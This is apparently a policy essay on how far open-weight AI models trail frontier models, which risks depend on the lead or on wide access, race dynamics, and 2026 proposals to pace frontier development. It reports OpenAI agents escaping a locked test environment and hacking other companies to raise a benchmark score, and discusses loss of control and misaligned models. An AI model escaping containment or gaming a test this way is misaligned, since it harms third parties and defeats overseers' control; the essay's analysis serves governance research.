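| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
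| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4.5 months |

Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 trails the leading models range from 3.4 to nearly 7 months. Epoch AI's two indexes show open models further behind in hacking than in general ability, whereas CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2.

### No comparable figure for biology

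These gaps in months were all measured on cyber tasks or general ability, not biology, and AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results. In its trends report, AISI found that frontier models outperform experts with doctorates at planning experiments and solving laboratory problems, but it did not report how far behind open models are in these skills.

GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biological questions, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. But CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were accurate. The results are therefore evidence of weaker safeguards, but they don't show much about how useful the model would be to someone making a weapon.

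General science tests are a poor way to measure the biology gap. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, level with Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8. All the leading models score near the maximum, so the test barely distinguishes them, and a model that answers exam questions well may still be little help in a laboratory. The biology gap could be shorter or longer than the cyber gap.

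### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tasks matters most. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics, public) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs, public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% |

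The mathematics test alone suggests no gap, but PortBench shows a large one. One reason to trust PortBench more is that it is private, so developers cannot train on its questions, even by accident. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a more extreme case. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, it scored above GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. Yet it failed every attempt at the network that GPT-6 Astra completed in every finished run. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single number because that hides which abilities the open models have matched.

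A small error in a model's score can also cause a large error in the estimated gap in months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, it would have been matched with GPT-5 instead of Gemini 3 Pro, and the gap would have grown from about five months to more than eight. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap between open and closed models. Much of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike, so the comparison may be more reliable than the interval suggests.

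CAISI and AISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off. These safeguards block many of ordinary customers' requests for help with attacks, and The Decoder points out that they also hide the models' strongest hacking abilities from anyone who tries to distil them. The published gaps are therefore right for estimating when a capability will become public, but they overstate the advantage of a criminal with an ordinary account at a leading lab. An open model that refuses nothing may already be more useful to such a person, and AISI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks in its tests.

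The size of the gap also depends on which dates are used. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's online service, which opened about a week and a half before the weights were due. The gap is nearly five months if it is measured to the publication of the weights. Epoch AI noted that Mythos 5 was only modestly better than April's Mythos Preview on cyber tests. If Mythos Preview could have done equally well on AISI's new networks, the capability was six or seven months old when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were published.

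Counting from release dates also leaves out the time a developer has a model before releasing it, as it will for Astra. OpenAI wrote before Astra's release that early tests could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was delaying the release because of these tests.

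### Hardware and the concentration of compute

Few people own a computer that can run the best open models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters at 8-bit precision, or one byte each. The weights alone therefore need about 2.8 terabytes of memory, which takes roughly twenty of Nvidia's 141-gigabyte H200 chips. But an attacker can rent the chips or pay a company that already runs the model, so hardware mainly limits who can run it in private. Faisal puts the cost of a successful Kimi K3.1 Pro attack in AISI's tests at about $42 through Moonshot's service.

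Frontier developers need far more hardware, and most of it is in the United States. The country has about 72% of the AI computing capacity installed worldwide since 2022, and China has about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. The location of chips is only a rough guide to who uses them, since developers can rent chips abroad.

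Epoch AI's estimates of training compute give a more direct comparison between developers. Several open models from 2025 and early 2026, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were trained with between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations. Estimates for closed models from 2025 include 3.3 × 10^25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. These closed models used from about six to more than a hundred times as much compute as the open ones.

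Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it on Epoch AI's index, with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, better algorithms would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 2.3 over that period. Distillation or better training data could explain some of the remaining difference, but so could an error in the estimate of GPT-5's compute, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

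## Which dangers depend on the lead and which on wide access

A few companies' lead protects against some AI dangers but hardly matters for others. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid. She compares the falling cost of a fixed capability to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with enough land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

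Making a pandemic pathogen is a fixed capability, because a virus spreads just as well if somebody else has a better model than the person who released it. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, the biologist Esvelt (2021) named two requirements: knowing of a virus that would cause a new pandemic, and obtaining an infectious sample. Esvelt knew of nobody who had such a weapon but expected thousands of people to acquire one in the near future. A year later, Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* put the number at tens of thousands of skilled individuals within a decade. Both figures are forecasts. Obtaining the sample is also a physical obstacle, which an AI model cannot remove just by answering questions.

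Hacking is a contest between attacker and defender, so the same open-weight model may fail against a bank and succeed against a hospital.

Other dangers begin at the frontier. Military superiority requires a lead by definition. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. If it happens during automated AI research, it will probably happen first at a leading company, because leading companies get each new capability first and have the most computers to run it on. Toner's case for adapting to the spread of AI leaves out loss of control. Although people have long experience with criminals using new tools, they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

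### The arithmetic of many holders

For a fixed capability, the number of people who hold it matters a great deal. The physician Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a simple model. Let E be the number of holders who could each end civilisation, and P the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that civilisation survives y years is:

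C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

The same formula works for smaller catastrophes. If P is 0.1%, it gives:

| Holders | Chance of a catastrophe within a year | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 139 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.7 |

A thousand holders would cause one catastrophe a year on average. The chance of at least one in a given year is 63% rather than 100% because some years would have several and others none.

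*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) shows that the time until the risk of civilisation ending reaches 50% is roughly 0.7/(E × P), where E is the number of people who hold a weapon capable of ending it and P is the yearly chance that each of them does so. Ten times as many holders therefore shorten that time as much as a tenfold rise in P. To estimate E for a future biological weapon, Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had written at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of creating a plague that ends civilisation, the median survival time is 3.8 years. With 2,755 holders, it is 251 years. The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, and publishing on genetics is far from proof that someone could build a weapon. Sotos also defines a holder as someone who can both make the weapon and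 deliver it, and good defences reduce the number of holders.

The model assumes that all holders are equally dangerous. Suppose instead that 990 of the thousand would never attack and the other ten each have a 10% yearly chance of doing so. The average is still 0.1%, and the chance of at least one attack in a year is 65%, almost the same as before. But the remedy is different, because stopping the 990 would not reduce the risk.

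It matters more whether the average risk per holder changes as access spreads. The first five holders might be companies and governments with a lot to lose, and the next thousand might include criminals. Or most newcomers might be hobbyists with no wish to hurt anyone. If the average among a thousand holders were 0.01% a year, the total risk would be 9.5% a year.

The model also assumes that holders act independently, which can badly overstate the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a weapon works at all, and that if it does, each holder has a 1% yearly chance of using it. One holder still poses a yearly risk of 0.1%, and five pose about 0.5%. But a thousand holders pose a risk of about 10%, rather than the 63% implied by independence, because there is a 90% chance that the weapon works for none of them. Sotos notes that letting P vary around its average shortens expected survival. That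 is true if P differs between holders, but uncertainty about P that all holders share lengthens it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes a more general argument about destructive technology. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have found the method, and no government could have eliminated glass and batteries. Some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

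Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global cooperation problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

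Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could bring this about:

- Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction (Type-1).
- A few powerful actors can cause it and have an incentive to do so, for example because whoever strikes first wins (Type-2a).
- A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming (Type-2b).
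- A technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people set off a disaster by accident (Type-0).

In Bostrom's classification, an easily made pandemic virus would be a Type-1 vulnerability. He places the race to build superintelligent AI under Type-2a, because competition can push even a leading developer to skimp on safety.

For Type-1 vulnerabilities, Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of people with apocalyptic motives would help much. Halving that number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, even to within a factor of a hundred, how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation. (In the example with a thousand equally dangerous holders, halving their number cuts the yearly risk from 63% to 39%.) Bostrom finds two general remedies, stronger global governance and extremely effective policing. At the extreme, everyone would wear a device with cameras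 and microphones, which at $140 per person a year would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom does not recommend this outright and leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that he had yet to see any data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. By one index of lethality, a nuclear weapon and an AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar. Hanson also worried that extreme scenarios lead to bad policy, and wanted the unfamiliar dangers of strong government to get as much attention as its benefits.

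Hanson's evidence counts against the view that the world has steadily become more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, because a single future invention could make that hypothesis true. A virus that spreads by itself, for example, would not fit Sandberg's pattern, because the damage would no longer depend on the attacker's budget. But Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't specify a date or a technology, so even a long run of safe years can hardly refute it. The hypothesis is therefore little help in deciding how much surveillance to accept now.

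### How offence and defence scale

Bostrom's argument is strongest where attackers keep their advantage no matter how much defenders spend. A field is offence-dominant if attack is cheaper or faster than defence even when both sides have the same tools. Critics complained that this idea had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, answered by comparing what an attacker must spend to take territory with what the defender has spent on its forces.

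*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete wall, because an attacker can go around it. In 1940, Germany went around the French fortifications, which did not cover the border with Belgium.

Their model of hacking concerns zero-days, flaws in software that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Let N be the number of flaws, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defender finds. If each side finds flaws at random, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

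S = A × (N − D)/N

If there are 100 flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the attacker does best when each side finds half of them. The last column of the table gives the model's results for ten attackers who search independently.

| Flaws found by each party | Zero-days for one attacker | Zero-days known to at least one of ten attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 59 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
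| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. Many attackers together find almost every flaw the defender misses, so safety depends on how close the defender gets to finding all of the flaws.

The model is optimistic in assuming that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime and that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. Many users install patches late, and attackers can already use open-weight models to turn published patches into attacks. The security researcher Eric Rescorla had argued earlier that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws defenders find, so finding more of them hardly helps. The model gives the same result as long as both sides find only a small share of the flaws. But attackers and defenders who use similar AI tools may find similar flaws, and this overlap helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe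 call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous.

They also describe conditions that together are enough for defence to win in the end. A fully defended point must be safe, the defender must be able to cover every point, and the attack as a whole must fail if it fails everywhere. Missile defence probably doesn't meet them, because a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. Suppose it fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each has a 50% chance of hitting. On average, 2.5 missiles out of ten get through, and 25 out of a hundred, so more spending on both sides only helps the attacker.

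Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work, but their conditions suggest why biology is worrying. Nobody can prepare a vaccine against every possible virus. Anthropic fears that capable models could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. *Delay, Detect, Defend* also argues that a virus can spread faster than anyone can distribute vaccines or antivirals, and it proposes protective equipment for all essential workers. Equipment that blocks any airborne virus would come much closer to covering every point of attack than a separate vaccine for each virus.

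When states face each other, making attack easier does not always leave them worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They are best off when defence has a large advantage. They are worst off when offence has a moderate advantage, because they then pay for large arsenals and still fight large wars. When offence has a very strong advantage, wars are likely but shorter and less destructive. This offers little reassurance about pandemics started by terrorists, who may not care about the losses.

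### A careless follower

Suppose a leading company trains a powerful model with great care. Six months later, a follower trains an equally capable model but skips the safety work, and the model turns out to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Loss of control is then a danger outside the frontier too. How serious it is depends on whether a misaligned model becomes a threat once it reaches a fixed level of ability, or only when it is more capable than the systems around it.

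If the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, every follower that reaches that level adds its own chance of disaster, so the total risk grows with the number of holders. This effect may be even stronger than it is for deliberate misuse, because a catastrophe can happen without anyone wanting it. Bostrom warns that caution by one developer does little good if "an onrush of incautious actors" gets the same technology before the world has found some other protection.

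If relative strength decides the outcome, the leaders offer some protection. Suppose people with AI systems they control hold 99% of the world's computers, money and other resources, and a misaligned system holds 1%. If those people formed 99 groups with equal resources, each group could use the same strategy as the misaligned system to gain influence, so people should keep about 99% of the influence. A follower with less compute would also run fewer copies of its model and improve it more slowly.

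However, this argument assumes that the misaligned system is competing for influence. Copying its strategy would not protect against a system that released a pandemic virus or shut down power grids. Even a misaligned model well behind the frontier is therefore dangerous in any field where attack beats defence. The danger from a careless follower starts at the frontier but comes to depend on wide access as more developers catch up. In the meantime, the leaders can look for safety methods and share them. Followers are more likely to adopt those methods if they cost little and don't make the model less capable.

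### What a few developers can still govern

Military superiority and the first loss of control during automated research are the dangers most likely to be manageable through a few developers. Only a few companies and governments have to change course, although competition gives each of them a reason not to. Bostrom notes that a more peaceful attitude in even a few powerful states could help greatly with dangers of this kind. However, reducing one of these dangers conflicts with reducing the other. A large lead gives a state room to slow down for safety, but it could also give that state military superiority.

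The leading developers can help defenders against hacking by giving them better tools early, but they cannot keep a given capability from attackers for long.

Restricting the capability to a few holders can mainly delay the danger of a pandemic. In the example with a 0.1% yearly chance per holder, the yearly risk is 0.5% with five holders and 63% with a thousand. Keeping the capability among five holders for another year holds that year's risk at 0.5%, but the risk rises to 63% once a thousand people have it, unless somebody has used the delay to build defences. Lasting control has to come from other measures, such as screening DNA orders. *Delay, Detect, Defend* estimates that if all companies that make DNA to order screened their orders securely, unauthorised access would fall more than a hundredfold. If that left ten of the thousand holders able to obtain a virus, the yearly risk would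 be about 1%.

Pan and Cheng argue in *Unleashing AI for Peace* (2025) that arms control aimed at states is no longer enough, because nobody can monitor an open-weight model running on a terrorist's own computer. They suggest taxing AI products according to how much they could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. This would give developers a reason to build in safeguards or restrict access before release, but only in countries that collect the tax, and a model published elsewhere would still be available to everyone.

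## Slowing the frontier by agreement among the leading labs

The leading companies could reduce the danger of losing control during automated AI research by slowing down together. The argument for such an agreement has four premises:

- The gravest risks appear first at the frontier.
- Only a few companies are at the frontier.
- Those companies can check whether the others have slowed down.
- Followers will not overtake them in the meantime.

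Recent events support the claim about where the risks appear for loss of control, but the claim is much weaker for misuse. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

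There are few enough leading companies for them to negotiate an agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company favoured a slowdown coordinated with its rivals. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, lists those rivals as Anthropic, SpaceX, Google DeepMind, Meta and perhaps others. All of them are American or American-owned, so an agreement among them would leave out every Chinese developer.

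Companies want an agreement because slowing down alone would hurt them and may achieve little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, and no lab paused. But in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that the danger is now great enough for any lab to be better off stopping alone, and that each lab that stops makes it easier for the next. Mowshowitz was not yet convinced, but agreed that whether a lab is better off stopping alone depends on how dangerous the situation is.

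### Why competitors cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

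Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now less safe, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

Adding teams to the race reduces safety, because each team in a crowded race is unlikely to win and so has little to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

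The table gives the probability of disaster from the model's formulas when enmity is at its maximum (e = 1) and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With five fully informed teams, halving the enmity lowers the risk from 67% to 45%. But extra teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

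Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust, and making agreements that stop a race to the bottom. Their model also gives labs a reason to be careful about how they verify an agreement, because inspections that reveal how advanced each lab is could make the race more dangerous if the labs remain free to respond by cutting back on safety. The model describes rivalry at the frontier well, but it assumes the first AI ends the race, so it can't show what happens when a slower developer builds the same system six months later.

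An experiment with human players gives some support to the model's account of competition. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move and to who was ahead, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. There is some hope in this for a slowdown agreement, since players who copy each other's recklessness might also copy each other's restraint. But the effect of being behind suggests that the lab in last place will be the hardest to keep in the agreement. The experiment is only weak evidence of how companies with billions of dollars at stake would behave.

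### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and 1,324 in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). A little under half of the signatories worked at Anthropic. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both companies endorsed the letter, but SpaceX's AI staff were absent from the signatories.

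Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued for slowing down now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face break-in suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He considered today's models much more informative and thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

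His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

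In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier companies with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still opposed stopping development, which he considered infeasible and undesirable.

Under the speed limit, a company that has trained a model that advances the frontier has to wait before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

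A waiting period has little effect on a company that takes six months over each model, but it becomes more restrictive as research speeds up. Samuel Hammond, a supporter of pacing whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects fully automated research to produce a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours. If each generation is needed to build the next, a wait of 60 to 90 days allows only four to six generations a year, however fast the research is, while a wait of 14 days allows 26. The limit is looser in practice because the company can keep using its older models during the wait.

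In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's 14-day delay hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a critical level. Delaying each by 14 days would add only twelve weeks in total, while the proposed legal wait would add twelve to eighteen months. Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step, so the legal wait is the fairer test of his plan. But Anthropic's commitment shows how little a company is ready to give up while its competitors have promised nothing comparable.

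### Moving compute away from capabilities research

A company could observe a waiting period and still use nearly all its compute to develop better models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, therefore propose limiting the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. In their example, a company uses 66% of its compute to make models more capable. Under pacing, that share falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Customers get more use out of existing models, so the company can keep earning money from its chips.

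Outsiders could verify this in four steps:

- The company records every job that runs on its chips, with details such as who started it, which model and data it used, and how many chip-hours it took.
- It converts the different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs, using both AI and people, into those that improve capabilities and those that don't.
- It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of some 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities category.
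- An independent auditor checks the figures.

The second step is the hardest, because much safety research also makes models more useful. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This rule makes cheating harder but may discourage some useful safety research. They think a company under strong pressure could get around the basic version of the scheme, for example by using outside computers or misclassifying its work. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6%, but no company has yet tried to cheat the scheme. The same records could show whether a company had used a new model in its research during a waiting period.

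Capping the share of compute that a company spends on capabilities would slow it only temporarily if its total compute keeps growing. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces capabilities compute by a factor of 3.3. If the company's stock of chips doubles every nine months, its capabilities compute will return to the earlier level in about 15 months. Better algorithms would restore the old pace sooner. An agreement meant to last longer would need to lower the share over time or limit total compute.

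Amodei's evaluators and Dean and Larsen's auditors could together make it fairly hard for a lab to cheat on a large scale. A small group with a promising new algorithm would be much harder to detect.

### The antitrust problem

An agreement between competitors to slow down may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they treat some kinds as illegal per se, whatever the parties' reasons. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause has the same form, because competitors agree not to develop or release products.

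The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk. If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and orders pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Felstead points out that the features that make an agreement effective, such as verification and penalties, are also evidence in court that it exists.

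Even if a court agrees to weigh benefits and harms, it may not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act rests on the judgment that competition produces better results. A court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, since they fall mostly on people who are not customers. But a lab would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out, and a friendly federal government could not stop state attorneys general from suing.

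Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires companies to stop at defined thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei's November plan would avoid most of the antitrust problem in this way. Hammond proposes a smaller change, an industry consortium with narrow antitrust exemptions that would share safety practices, pay for independent tests and enforce coordinated delays. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also issue new guidelines on how they would treat safety agreements.

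Some people doubt that the labs need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before addressing safety. That is clearly true of steps a company takes by itself, such as admitting evaluators or delaying its own training, but much less clearly true of a promise to slow down only if competitors do.

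### How much of the lead a slowdown costs

Let G be the leaders' lead over the best follower, in months, and let P be the months of progress that the leaders give up. Half speed for six months gives P = 3. Let k be the share of the followers' progress that depends on the leaders' outputs, for example on new models to distil. When the leaders give up P months, the followers lose kP months, so the remaining lead is:

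G − P + kP = G − (1 − k)P

For a lead of six months, the formula gives:

| Progress given up | k = 0 (independent followers) | k = 0.5 | k = 1 (fully dependent followers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | None | 3 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | Followers 6 months ahead | None | 6 months |

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. This is the case where k = 0. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would need a longer lead, a promise from China or dependent followers. With a six-month lead, the leaders can slow down by one year without falling behind only if k is at least 0.5, and by two years only if it is at least 0.75. With a lead of 4.5 months, roughly what AISI's December tests suggest for hacking, those minimums rise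 to 0.63 and 0.81.

The formula assumes that leaders and followers would otherwise advance at the same pace. If Anthropic has doubled its pace, as METR thinks, and followers have not sped up, then Anthropic could return to its old pace and keep its existing lead, though the lead would stop growing. The formula also assumes that every leader takes part and that followers gain no staff, customers or chips from the slowdown. It treats k as constant, but during a long slowdown followers would have good reason to do more research of their own, which would lower k.

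Dependent followers also feel the slowdown only after a delay. Suppose a follower copies each of the leader's models six months after it comes out. If the leader stops for three months, the follower keeps copying models from before the stop, and the lead shrinks to three months. The lead grows back to six months later, when the follower reaches the three-month period in which nothing new came out. If the leader stopped for a year, the follower would draw level after six months and have nothing left to copy. It could not overtake the leader, but the leader would have no lead for the remaining six months.

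### How far followers depend on the leaders

Nobody has measured k. The essay *America First* collects the available evidence and argues that the United States might be able to slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the independent researcher Gavin Leech published a rough estimate of how much different factors had contributed to the model. *America First* infers from this estimate that slowing American models would very plausibly slow open models from other countries too. But it also doubts how confident Leech would be in the estimate and calls its own argument speculation.

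The followers are only slightly behind despite their limited hardware, which is indirect evidence that they depend on the leaders. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, and that this is worth a lead of one to two years. That agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a tenfold difference in budget was worth 1.3 years. But the measured lead is only three to seven months, and distillation is a plausible explanation for the difference.

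The Decoder reports that Anthropic says Chinese labs stay close by distilling American models and by using American chips, which they smuggle in or use through foreign data centres. Of the two, only distillation makes followers depend on new American models. The chips would work just as well if American labs slowed down. Chinese labs have also invented techniques that American labs now use, so k cannot be close to 1 for all of the Chinese labs' progress.

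The same caution applies to Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 with far less compute. Even if Moonshot saved all of that compute by distilling an existing model, that would not show how fast it could improve without new models to copy.

A plan that works only if k is high is therefore a gamble. A three-month slowdown is fairly safe in this respect, because the leaders keep half of a six-month lead even if the followers are completely independent. A year-long slowdown could eliminate that lead. *America First* suggests measuring how much of each foreign release derives from public American models, which would be worth doing before any long slowdown.

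Leaders could also withhold new models from the public while continuing to improve them internally. Followers would then have less to copy, so the leaders would keep or extend their lead. But this would not reduce the danger of losing control during automated research, which is the main reason for slowing down.

### Known dangers keep spreading

A slowdown delays new capabilities but does much less to slow the spread of existing ones, because followers can still study and copy the leaders' current models. AISI expects open-weight models to catch up during 2027 with the closed models of December 2026, and a slowdown that began now would hardly change that.

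Suppose the leading labs are two months away from a new dangerous capability, and open-weight models would normally reach it six months after they do. Now the leading labs stop all progress for three months.

| | No slowdown | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders have the capability | Month 2 | Month 5 | Month 5 | Month 5 |
| Open-weight models have it | Month 8 | Month 8 | Month 9.5 | Month 11 |
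| Time in between | 6 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 6 months |

In every case, the leaders gain three months to make the new system safe. The effect on misuse depends on k. If followers are independent, criminals get the capability in month 8 with or without the slowdown, so defenders have three months to use the leaders' model before then instead of the usual six. Defenders can recover some of that loss if the leaders spend the slowdown repairing software with the models they already have. If followers are fully dependent, the slowdown also protects against misuse, because it delays public access by three months and still leaves defenders six months.

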